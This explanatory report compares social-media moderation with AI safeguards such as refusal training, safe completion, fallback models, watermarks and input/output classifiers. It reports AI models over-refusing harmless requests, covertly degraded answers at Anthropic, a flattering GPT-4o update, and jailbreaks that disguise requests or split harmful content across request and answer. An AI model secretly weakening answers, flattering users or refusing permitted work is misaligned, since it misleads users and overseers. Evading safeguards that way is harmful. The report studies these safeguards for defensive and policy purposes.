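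On Facebook, the chronological feed increased political content by about 15% and content from untrustworthy sources by about 69%, but reduced uncivil content. Participants with the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time on the platform than the average US user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time there than the algorithmic group. After three months, however, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on political knowledge, polarisation over issues or affective polarisation, which is hostility towards people who support the other party.

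A second experiment removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that these users clicked and reacted less and knew clearly less about the news. Political news in their feeds fell by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. The second reduction was small in absolute terms, because untrustworthy sources had supplied only 2.6% of the average feed. Political attitudes again did not change significantly. People lost real news along with the falsehoods, which is a considerable drawback for a measure that didn't make them less polarised.

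More selective changes produced similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment with 23,377 users that cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. It found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including belief in false claims. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) describes another experiment from the same election, which reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% on both platforms and found no measurable effect on numerous outcomes specified in advance. The paper also reports that a small part of the audience accounted for much of the exposure, so an average across all users could hide an effect on the users who saw these sources most.

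Critics of the chronological experiment later argued that the temporary emergency measures Facebook introduced around the November 2020 vote made the control group's feed cleaner than usual. The measures don't undermine the random assignment, so the comparison between the groups is still sound, but it only covers the algorithm Facebook was running in those months. In an ordinary period, the algorithm might have shown more untrustworthy content, and the 69% gap might have been smaller. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that Facebook's normal algorithm is harmless.

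All of these experiments are also limited because changing the feeds of some thousands of readers gives politicians and publishers almost no reason to write differently. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this point about the work by Guess and colleagues. Its own study of Twitter found that users felt worse about their political opponents after reading tweets chosen for engagement than after reading tweets in chronological order. Zuckerberg's case for demotion was mainly about the incentives of people who post, so experiments on readers leave it largely untested.

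*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) did find a change in attitudes. The researchers didn't need X's cooperation, because participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed and reordered it in about three seconds. A language model scored each political post on eight factors, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. Before the reordering, flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

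In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained at least some politics completed the study. After three days with a normal feed, one group spent a week with the flagged posts pushed far down, which made their exposure to those posts 91.2% lower than the control group's. Afterwards, they rated their warmth towards the other party 2.11 degrees higher than the control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. A parallel experiment increased exposure by 23.1% and made people 2.48 degrees colder.

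Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in American polarisation, which makes two degrees sound like a lot. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero, but the opposite effect in the parallel experiment makes chance a less likely explanation. The final survey came only a day after the treatment ended. People with the cleaner feed also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, by about 5 and 4 points out of 100, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey. The study found no significant loss of reposts, likes or time spent on X, which weakens the commercial objection to demotion.

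The results may differ from those of 2020 because Piccardi and colleagues demoted openly hostile posts, whereas the earlier experiments reordered the whole feed or acted on broad types of source. The platforms, years and lengths of treatment also differed, so the cause is uncertain. The safest conclusion for a risk officer is that demotion can reliably reduce exposure, but that any claim that it changes what people believe needs separate evidence.

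### What labels and Community Notes add

Martel and Rand's 2023 review, *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, concludes that warnings reduce belief in flagged falsehoods and willingness to share them. The size of the effect depends on the label's wording and design and on the content. Warnings generally work across party lines. Much of this evidence comes from survey experiments, in which people see a headline and its warning together, but on a live platform many readers see the post before anyone has checked it.

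The effect of labels is also harder to judge from real posts. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli et al., 2026) cites an earlier finding that posts with warnings received more engagement than posts without them. The warnings may have attracted attention, but platforms also tend to label posts that are already popular, and a simple comparison can't separate these two explanations.

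Community Notes, which began on Twitter, replaces professional fact-checkers with volunteers. A contributor proposes a note, other contributors rate it, and the note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This partly protects notes from partisan voting, but gathering ratings takes time, and many proposed notes never appear.

Slaughter and colleagues measured how much delay weakens labelling in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025). They followed about 40,000 posts on X for which someone had proposed a note, and estimated how each labelled post would have spread without one. Reposts fell by nearly half after a note appeared, but by only a little over a tenth over the whole life of the post. Roughly three-quarters of the reposts expected without a note must therefore have happened before it arrived.

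The same delay would weaken the label on the earlier rumour about polling hours. That label saved 50 votes when every reader saw it, but it would save only about 12 if it appeared after three-quarters of the views. A classifier can demote the rumour within seconds, though with less certainty that the claim is false. It is often sensible to demote a post mildly at first, then label it if a fact-check finds it false or lift the demotion if it is true.

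### Combining the measures

Very little research looks at how a platform should mix its measures over time. Tessa and colleagues simulated a platform with 10,000 users over 100 time steps and gave a moderator five options for each post. They based the assumed effects on earlier studies:

- No action changes nothing.
- A warning leaves the post alone and makes its author's future posts 10% less harmful.
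- Demotion removes 75% of the post's contribution to harm, activity and engagement, without changing how the author behaves.
- Removal eliminates the post's whole contribution and lowers both the harmfulness and the amount of the author's later posting by 20%.
- A ban removes the post and ends the author's activity.

The simulation penalised moderators for missing a target on harm, losing activity or engagement, and using severe measures against minor offences, so lower scores are better. Deleting every post above a fixed level of harm scored 0.677, slightly worse than doing nothing (0.621), because it drove away so much activity. Matching the severity of the measure to the severity of the post scored 0.315. The best moderator also adjusted its choices to the state of the whole platform, and scored 0.065. It used bans only briefly at the start and preferred milder measures, although it intervened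 more often than the moderator that deleted posts.

During a surge of harmful posts on the simulated platform, the same moderator still did best, scoring 0.661 against 1.241 (lower is better) for the one that simply matched its response to a post's severity. It also switched to stronger measures for the more harmful posts. This supports having a separate plan for elections or riots.

The ranking of strategies depends partly on value judgements the researchers built into the model. They gave harm, activity, engagement and proportionality equal weight, and treated the activity of an unmoderated platform as the ideal. The results largely held when they tried other weights and targets. The model also assumes that every effect on users is permanent and that demotion doesn't influence what people post next. If Zuckerberg was right that demotion discourages provocative posts, the simulation undervalues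 demotion. The numbers are useful to regulators for comparing ways of making decisions, but not for forecasting what would happen on a real service.

### The dispute over undisclosed demotion

When Facebook first published its list of about three dozen types of content it demotes, Benton Institute's *Facebook is starting to share more about what it demotes* objected that demotion cut the reach of posts without their authors' knowledge. The list also omitted how much reach a post would lose. New America criticised Facebook for not defining "demotion" clearly enough to show whether a post went to the very bottom of the feed.

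An author who isn't notified can't appeal, and a classifier's mistakes may go uncorrected for years. Those mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. Byman notes that automated moderation is more likely to mislabel posts by Black users as hate speech. Readers can't easily spot the mistakes either. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74.2% of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X.

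Defenders of demotion can reply that a ranked feed has no neutral order, and that a platform can't explain to every author why a post ranks below another. Detailed notices would also help spammers find the classifier's threshold. Meta has published the categories of content it demotes and describes its demotions as "consistent with user controls" (Meta, 2024). But those controls are for readers, and they don't help an author whom a classifier has wrongly marked as a source of falsehoods.

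The reply works better for general ranking than for a judgement about a particular post. A public explanation is probably enough when a platform gives less weight to angry reactions, but a person has a much stronger claim to notice and appeal when the platform decides that their post is false or probably breaks a rule. The DSA makes a similar distinction. Article 17 requires a service to give the user reasons when it demotes a post as illegal or contrary to its terms, and Article 20 requires all but the smallest platforms to give users a way to complain. Disputes remain likely over personalised ranking, where a service may say that it has made no decision about the post.

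### What Meta and X have changed since January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end professional fact-checking in the United States and introduce notes similar to X's. Meta would also drop some restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender, according to Hendrix (2025). Zuckerberg said the old system had produced "too many mistakes and too much censorship". EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that automated scanning would concentrate on severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. Meta acted on 366 million pieces of spam in the first quarter of 2025, down from 436 million a year earlier, but its actions against fake accounts rose from 631 million to 1 billion.

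Meta's use of the three responses now differs by country. Outside the United States, Meta may demote a post that a fact-checking partner rates as false, and may demote everything from a page that repeatedly shares such posts, according to Meta's *Our approach to misinformation*. In the United States, users can add a note with context if enough contributors agree that it helps. The same false claim can therefore lose reach in France but get at most a note in Ohio.

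Meta has also shortened its list of demotions. In July 2025 it removed fourteen guidelines from its *Content Distribution Guidelines*, including those on sensational health claims, suspiciously viral posts, repeat offenders and unsafe reporting about suicide. The change log gives no reason for thirteen of the removals, so an outsider can't tell whether Meta stopped each demotion or only stopped listing it. Meta had already removed the guideline on borderline content in October 2023, when it moved to personalised ranking. It now makes such posts less visible to people who prefer not to see them. This gives readers more choice, but it weakens the incentive Zuckerberg described in 2018, because a provocative post can still reach the people most willing to see it.

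Meta's Oversight Board has recommended that Meta act faster in a crisis by looking for dangerous misinformation itself, without waiting for signals from outside partners. Meta replied in May 2026 that it already did this, according to its *Oversight Board recommendations*.

X kept Community Notes and in 2025 began a trial that let AI systems draft notes, which human contributors still rate. Faster drafting could shorten the delay before a note appears, but contributors would still need time to rate it. X has also adopted the Grok-based recommender that the Commission is investigating.

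## Write the rules for what a model will answer

An AI model can respond to a request in three ways that roughly match Facebook's: it can refuse, give a less detailed or less capable answer, or add information that helps the user stay safe. Suppose someone asks a chatbot which household cleaners give off a dangerous gas when mixed. Most people who ask this want to avoid an accident or have just had one. A few may want to hurt somebody, and the wording doesn't show the person's intent.

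### Refuse the request

Developers usually teach a model to refuse in three steps:

1. Staff write rules. OpenAI (2025) publishes a Model Spec, which tells its models to follow instructions except in certain categories that require a refusal or a safe partial answer. Anthropic's equivalent is a "constitution". It mostly explains the reasons for a behaviour, and Anthropic keeps fixed bans for a few high-stakes cases.
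2. The developer trains the model on examples. These pair a prompt with an ideal answer, which may be a refusal, and training adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely. For its o1 and o3 models, OpenAI produced the examples by showing a model the written policy along with each prompt, while a second model discarded unsafe answers. It then trained on the prompts without the policy, so that the model would learn to apply the rules from memory.
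3. The developer trains on preferences. The model writes several answers, people or other models rate them, and further training makes the higher-rated kind more likely.

Writing rules for a model doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests models against their developers' specifications, gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. The Model Spec discouraged flattery, but OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which encouraged it.

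The three steps mainly change which requests the model answers, and none of them deletes what it learned from its original training text. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two prompts about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 supplied the technical figures when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a blunter version asked for the same figures. Users can't find a post on a platform that has deleted it, but the information o3 withheld was still in the model. People can therefore get around refusals by disguising what they want, so refusal training works best against those who don't try.

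Refusal would be a bad rule for the question about cleaners. It would keep the information from someone with fumes in the bathroom, and a would-be poisoner could still get it from the warning on the bottle. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, the constitution covers almost the same question and directs Anthropic's model, Claude, to assume good intent and offer the information. The answer should change if the user adds that they want to use the gas on a neighbour. OpenAI's policy requires a refusal once someone states a clear intent to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

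### Give a partial answer

For an AI model, the closest equivalent to demoting content is answering with the dangerous detail left out. OpenAI adopted this approach, which it calls safe completion, with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its policy had depended on whether a prompt sought advice on wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. The model can answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods but no working instructions.

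As Yuan and colleagues explain, the training examples now include full answers, high-level answers, and refusals that give a reason and suggest alternatives. In the later stage of training, each answer receives a reward:

Reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a safer way to reach the same goal. With invented scores, possible answers to the question about cleaners might compare like this:

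| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with advice to ring a poison centre | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Products to keep apart, symptoms and first aid | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 |
| The same, plus details that would help a poisoner a little | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Full instructions for poisoning someone | 1 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI multiplied the scores, so a useful but dangerous answer earned nothing and a bare refusal earned very little. If OpenAI had added them, the dangerous answer would have scored close to the bare refusal.

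Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on ambiguous prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Because those two products differ in many other ways, a better comparison is between two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Safe completion made that model safer on ambiguous prompts and about as safe on the rest, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity.

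Helpfulness on malicious prompts also rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal gets the lowest score on this scale, so part of the gain came from the model no longer giving bare refusals.

The human ratings are more convincing because the reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts, and in the controlled pair they judged 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, against 87% for refusal training. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-training answer more helpful in 30%. GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were also milder than o3's. On 620 biology prompts, graders rated 14.7% of them moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3.

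These are OpenAI's own results. The graders marked each answer separately, so the results don't show whether someone could combine several harmless-looking answers into a dangerous method. A provider that adopts safe completion should test for that.

### Send the request to a weaker model

Anthropic and OpenAI have also "reduced" answers by changing which model writes them. OpenAI sent some cybersecurity requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the older GPT-5.2. Anthropic does this more widely. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that safeguard classifiers check every request to Fable 5 and 5.1, then Anthropic's most capable generally available models. If the classifiers flag a biology request, the less capable Opus 5 usually answers it. Flagged requests about offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8, which is older than Opus 5.

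The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The weaker model then handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, and the conversation then pauses instead. Companies that connect through the API have to set up the fallback themselves.

In the earlier bioweapon example, a model added 1,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose a classifier catches nine attempts in ten and sends them to a weaker fallback model, which raises each person's chance of success by 0.5 in 10,000 instead of 2. Expected deaths would fall to 325. Refusing the same attempts would cut them to 100, but everyone flagged by mistake would get no answer. This calculation leaves out the weaker model's own refusals, which would narrow the gap.

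Early figures showed few fallbacks overall, but a biologist would have met them constantly. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as finding that more than 95% of Fable sessions had none. However, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the model launched in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic argued that the alternative was to delay the model for everybody by weeks or months.

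In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it, and reported that about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to the weaker model in its own testing. Healthcare workers and people with everyday health questions benefited most. Anthropic didn't publish how many of the remaining fallbacks were mistakes, or how many dangerous requests the new classifier missed, so outsiders can't tell how much safety it gave up. Requests about toxicology, virology and drug design still go to the weaker model.

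At launch, the question about cleaners would probably have gone to the weaker model too. This would have made little difference to the user, because an older model can explain which cleaners not to mix, but it wouldn't have protected anyone either. A fallback is useful when the stronger model can provide dangerous information that the weaker one can't.

Fallbacks also make audits harder. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5, because some test prompts were refused and others were answered by Opus 4.8. Testers need to record which model wrote each answer, or they may credit one model with another's behaviour.

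### Add a warning, a referral or a mark

A good answer about cleaners would warn against mixing them and tell anyone with symptoms to get fresh air and call a poison centre. Safe-completion training rewards this kind of help. When GPT-5 declined the pyrotechnics request, it pointed the user to safety standards, manufacturers' data and licensed professionals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to adjust a model while it runs so that it still refuses but explains why and offers constructive alternatives.

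The reviewers in OpenAI's study judged how helpful an answer looked, but nobody checked whether users followed the advice to call the number or consult the professional. A provider that counts referrals as a mitigation should at least measure how often people act on them, especially in conversations about self-harm.

Provenance marks are meant for people who see an image or text after the user does and may not know that an AI made it. One method attaches a signed record of which tool made the file. The record is easy to check, but it is lost when someone takes a screenshot or uploads the file to a website that strips such data. The other method, watermarking, hides a signal in the content itself.

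In 2023, researchers at the University of Maryland proposed a text watermark that uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into two halves before each word. The model slightly favours one half. Ordinary text takes about half its words from the favoured side, so a 200-word passage would have about 100, with a standard deviation of 7. A marked passage with 140 would be 5.7 standard deviations above chance, which is very strong evidence of the watermark. If someone reworded half the passage, the count would drop to about 120, or 2.8 standard deviations. Roughly one human text in 430 would score that high by luck, so flagging every such score would lead to more than 2,000 false accusations across a million human-written school essays. In a 20-word post, even an intact watermark would reach only 1.8 standard deviations.

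Google watermarks text from its Gemini models, and it also says that thorough rewriting or translation greatly weakens detection. Watermarks are therefore more useful for recognising careless copying than for catching someone determined to hide where a text came from.

A mark that survives still has to change how people respond. In experiments published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that labelling headlines as AI-generated made people in the United States and Britain trust and share them less. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling headlines false. It occurred whether the headlines were true or false, so a label about origin also makes accurate content less credible.

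### Where the comparison with demotion fails

A chatbot usually answers one person at a time, so the developer can't limit how many people see an answer and can only change the answer itself. forumai observes that platforms have separate layers for content, ranking and recommendations, each with its own standards, whereas a chatbot's model handles all three. Chatbot developers also mostly lack the signals that platforms use to find misinformation, such as how fast a post is reshared.

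A developer also has less reason than a platform to leave a bad text up with a warning. Facebook labels a false post because somebody else wrote it, but a developer whose model makes a false statement about poisons can train the model to get it right. Courts may come to expect developers to make such corrections. In a case over the suicide of a fourteen-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot, a US federal judge treated the chatbot's output as a product rather than as protected speech. The parties settled in early 2026, so the broader question of liability is still open.

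Secrecy also has different consequences, because a developer who quietly weakens an answer may leave the user relying on something worse than it appears, while a platform that quietly demotes a post doesn't change its text.

Anthropic limited how Fable 5 would respond to requests about building advanced AI models, to avoid helping rivals who were willing to break its terms by using Claude to build competing models. It disclosed the limit in the model's 319-page system card, the document that describes its testing and safeguards. According to the passage quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), the safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and would work by altering the prompt, the model's internal signals or a small part of its weights. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

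Hiding a safeguard can help, because an attacker who sees a block knows to try different wording. But an engineer who receives deliberately poor code may spend days looking for the fault, and won't know to take the request elsewhere. The policy also fits badly with Anthropic's own constitution. Zvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage under which Claude should be open about any help it holds back and should not pass off a weakened answer as its best.

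Researchers, including AI safety specialists who usually side with Anthropic, objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limits visible. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, according to a company statement that Willison reproduced.

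Users remained suspicious after the policy ended. In November 2026, they again accused Claude of sabotaging their AI research, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, which relays a TechCrunch report. An Anthropic spokesman denied the accusation and blamed mistakes and excessive caution. He said the company had limited some research abilities in Fable 5.2, but that this was different from spoiling users' work. One software founder pointed out that questioning the model proves nothing, because it nearly always apologises after a session goes badly. Once a company has hidden one limit, users have trouble telling an ordinary error from another hidden limit.

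### Measure mistaken refusals

A model over-refuses when it refuses harmless requests. Developers usually measure this with prompts that sound dangerous but aren't. The over-refusal rate means little without the same model's rate of harmful answers, because a model that answers everything never over-refuses.

Anthropic's latest results show why both are needed. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model and still handled harmful single requests well. In September, it found that Mythos 5.1 also rarely over-refused, but responded badly to harmful single requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and a model can do well on them while the product around it still blocks many harmless questions, as Fable 5's biology classifier did. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month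 before Fable 5 launched, called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

Yang and Crosier Samuel, students on a Harvard AI safety course, describe a small test of whether better instructions can stop a model from refusing harmless requests. Their class gave a version of the DeepSeek R1 model different standing instructions and ran it on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The model tended to refuse more of them with very short instructions, or none, than with detailed ones, but the choice of safety training made a much larger difference. A company that builds on someone else's model can therefore expect only limited help from rewriting the instructions.

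Benchmarks can miss what annoys people in ordinary use. Gao and colleagues, whose study of 14 generative AI tools was mentioned earlier, also read 130 Reddit threads about creative work on six of them. Users of five tools reported blocks on harmless requests. For one user, an image generator rejected "headshot", apparently because the word can mean a shooting as well as a portrait. Writers on all six tools complained that filters ignored context and treated fights in a fantasy story or nudity in art as real harm. Some users stopped using a tool because they feared collecting warnings.

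The threads also contain many examples of filters stopping pornography, scams and hate speech, and some users were grateful. Gao and colleagues found the threads by searching for words such as "censor" and "ban", so the sample shows what goes wrong but not how often. They collected the threads in October 2024, before safe completion, and some of the problems may have eased since.

### Give reasons and a way to object

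The DSA requires platforms to give users reasons for their decisions and a way to complain, but users of AI tools have had much less. Gao and colleagues read the policies of 14 tools in late 2024. Only five clearly described a way to appeal outside the courts, and most of these appeals were for suspended accounts. When DreamStudio, an image generator, blurred a picture, it just advised the user to try another prompt.

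Asking the model why something was blocked doesn't help much. Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini reported explanations that made no sense, and ChatGPT couldn't explain why one of four pencil sketches of foxes had been censored. If a separate filter blocks an answer, the model may have no information about the decision and may generate a plausible but unfounded reason. The system that blocked the answer should therefore provide the notice.

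Anthropic's fallback notices are an improvement because they tell users that the model has changed, but they leave gaps. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that a file, a search result or a stored memory can set off the classifier, so users may look for a fault in their question when something else caused the block. They can report a mistake through a feedback button, but Anthropic promises only to use reports to improve the safeguards and doesn't offer a decision on the individual case. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, including those in biology. Users pay for these even when the block is a mistake, though Anthropic says that its false positive rates are lowest in the categories where it charges.

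The DSA probably doesn't fill these gaps. Article 17 applies to hosting services and Article 20 to online platforms, while the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. Both articles also mainly cover restrictions on users' accounts and the material users supply, whereas a refusal withholds the company's own output. Suspending a ChatGPT account might fall under Article 17 if a court decided that storing conversations makes the service a host, but this is untested.

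A provider can still adopt the useful parts voluntarily. It should make every refusal or fallback visible and name the general rule behind it, such as "hazardous chemistry". It needn't identify the phrase that triggered the block, because that would help people evade it. A full appeal over one question about cleaners would be excessive, because the user can rephrase it or look at the bottle. People whose work is blocked repeatedly have a stronger claim to a review by a person, and those who lose an account have the strongest. One DALL-E user in the Reddit study waited five months to get an account back.

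## Set up classifiers on inputs and outputs

Refusal training relies on the model itself to refuse harmful requests, whereas a safeguard classifier can block a request or answer even if the model would not refuse. Platforms have run similar software on posts for years. In both settings, a classifier's effectiveness depends heavily on how rare the harmful material is and how much damage a single missed item can do.

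### Build it step by step

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most of the steps have a counterpart in a platform's moderation pipeline:

1. Write the policy. Anthropic's staff listed what the classifier should block and what it should allow. They call this list a constitution, though it is separate from the document that guides Claude's general behaviour. Under the chemical weapons version, users can learn about the properties of household chemicals but not how to purify restricted ones. A platform's policy has to cover many more harms. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,000 in Meta's.
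2. Collect training examples. A platform can use its moderators' past decisions about real posts. Anthropic instead had a model without safety training write harmful and harmless requests and answers, then translated, reworded or disguised many of them. It also added harmless text from contractors, so that the classifier would learn what ordinary use looks like.
3. Check the prompt. An input classifier reads the request before the model answers, much as a platform scans a post at upload. The platform can also compare the upload with known illegal files, but a freshly worded request has no earlier copy to match.
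4. Check the answer as it streams. A chatbot shows its answer while it is still writing, so an output classifier scores the text again after every token, which is a word or part of one. It estimates whether the finished answer will be harmful and cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold. A platform has the whole post from the start and can still delete it a week later.
5. Set the threshold. Anthropic tried many combinations for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives, which are harmless items wrongly flagged. A platform faces the same choice for each of its rules.
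6. Decide what follows a flag. On Bluesky, software applies labels such as nudity and self-harm, while human moderators apply those for rudeness, intolerance and threats. Nobody can read a chat before the answer is due, so developers send doubtful cases to a stronger classifier, and people look at the accounts afterwards.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes this last step for GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable released model. Refusals and classifiers work during the conversation, and OpenAI also looks for abuse offline. It is stricter with accounts it considers higher-risk. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from these users. The card also describes a system for internal use that pages staff who can stop a task, but this system monitors the model for misbehaviour, not the user.

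The connections between the parts need testing too. During Anthropic's trials, a fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which made it look as if one person had completely defeated the classifiers.

### Count the harmless requests it blocks

Even an accurate classifier can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose it catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.38% of harmless ones, which is roughly what Anthropic's 2025 classifiers achieved in tests. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, 10 million requests include 100 harmful ones. The classifier catches 95 of these and blocks about 38,000 harmless requests, or about 400 for each harmful one it catches.

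The general formula is:

Wrong blocks per catch = (harmless items ÷ harmful items) × (false-positive rate ÷ detection rate)

Majumdar and colleagues found that 2.7% of a random sample of Bluesky posts were unsafe. On similar traffic, the same classifier would wrongly block only one item for every seven unsafe items it caught. The table shows both cases for 10 million items, along with results for a lower false-positive rate of 0.05%. The detection rate is 95% throughout.

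| Harmful share | False-positive rate | Harmful items caught | Harmless items blocked | Wrong blocks per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.38% | 95 | 38,000 | 400 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 95 | 5,000 | 53 |
| 2.7% | 0.38% | 256,500 | 36,974 | 0.14 |
| 2.7% | 0.05% | 256,500 | 4,865 | 0.02 |

The one-in-100,000 share is an assumption, and the real share depends on how narrowly the developer defines the harm. A provider should estimate the share in its own traffic before quoting an accuracy figure to a regulator.

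Average false-positive rates also don't show who gets blocked. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic, so most of the wrongful blocks fall on chemists and their students. This matters when a provider uses flags to suspend accounts. A toxicologist who asks similar questions all day may get a dozen wrong flags. If mistakes instead fell at random at a rate of 0.05%, only about one user in 800 would get two or more wrong flags in 100 requests, and a second flag would be fairly good evidence of bad intent. Because the number of flags depends partly on a person's occupation, someone should read the conversations before suspending an account.

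### Let the cost of a miss set the threshold

Suppose the classifier's score is an accurate probability, p, that an item is harmful. Blocking the item then does more good than harm if:

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a wrong block

If a miss is R times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold for blocking is a probability of 1 ÷ (R + 1). A platform might consider leaving up an insult about as bad as deleting a harmless joke, so R is 1 and it should remove a post only if the probability that it is an insult is above 50%. For a convincing phishing message, a miss might be 99 times as bad as a wrong block, which gives a threshold of 1%. If helping someone make a nerve agent is 99,999 times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold falls to one in 100,000.

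By the same reasoning, 400 wrong blocks per catch is acceptable if one miss does more than 400 times as much damage as one wrong block. That is easy to believe about a weapon but not about a crude joke. A single threshold for all kinds of harm would therefore be too strict for most of them or too lenient for the worst.

The formula is less useful when the threshold is very low. A threshold of one in 100,000 equals the share of harmful requests in the example, so a request with an average probability of being harmful would be on the borderline. Classifier scores are also rarely accurate enough to distinguish one chance in 100,000 from one in 10,000. Developers can instead decide how many false positives users would tolerate and then catch as many attacks as possible within that limit, as Anthropic did. They should still be able to explain why the limit suits the harm.

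A provider can also set different thresholds for different actions. A second check barely affects the user, so a weak suspicion is enough to justify it. Blocking an answer requires more evidence, and closing an account requires even more. Platforms do the same when they demote posts that are probably false and delete only those they are more sure about.

### What Anthropic's tests found

Sharma and colleagues first tested a strict prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, of whom an estimated 183 were active. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly all dangerous questions in a subject. The participants spent about 4,700 hours trying to get answers to ten questions. An answer counted if it had at least half as much detail as one from a model without safety training. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. But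 the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product.

For the second version, which dealt only with chemical weapons, the researchers expanded the list of permitted topics, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model. In automated tests, attacks succeeded 86% of the time against a model with refusal training alone and less than 5% of the time once the classifiers were added. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and the computing needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. The participants who attacked the prototype never tried to break this version, so the low success rate doesn't show what a determined person could achieve.

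Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the jailbreak success rate as 4.4%. It also reports that a bug bounty participant found one universal jailbreak for the first generation, whereas the 2025 paper reports none. The two accounts may cover different rounds of testing, and an auditor should ask whether they do.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Testers had beaten the older design by making the request and the answer each look harmless separately, so the new system judges them together. Its first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces as it writes. The probe checks all traffic with almost no extra computation and passes suspicious exchanges to a full classifier. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of all traffic and the system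 refused only 0.05%, so the great majority of exchanges that first looked suspicious were still answered.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. In the table, an attack counts as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Design | Computing, with the older design as 100 | Serious weaknesses found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
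| Older design, separate checks | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the drop in computing overhead. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1%, so overhead is no longer much of a reason for a large developer to leave out such classifiers.

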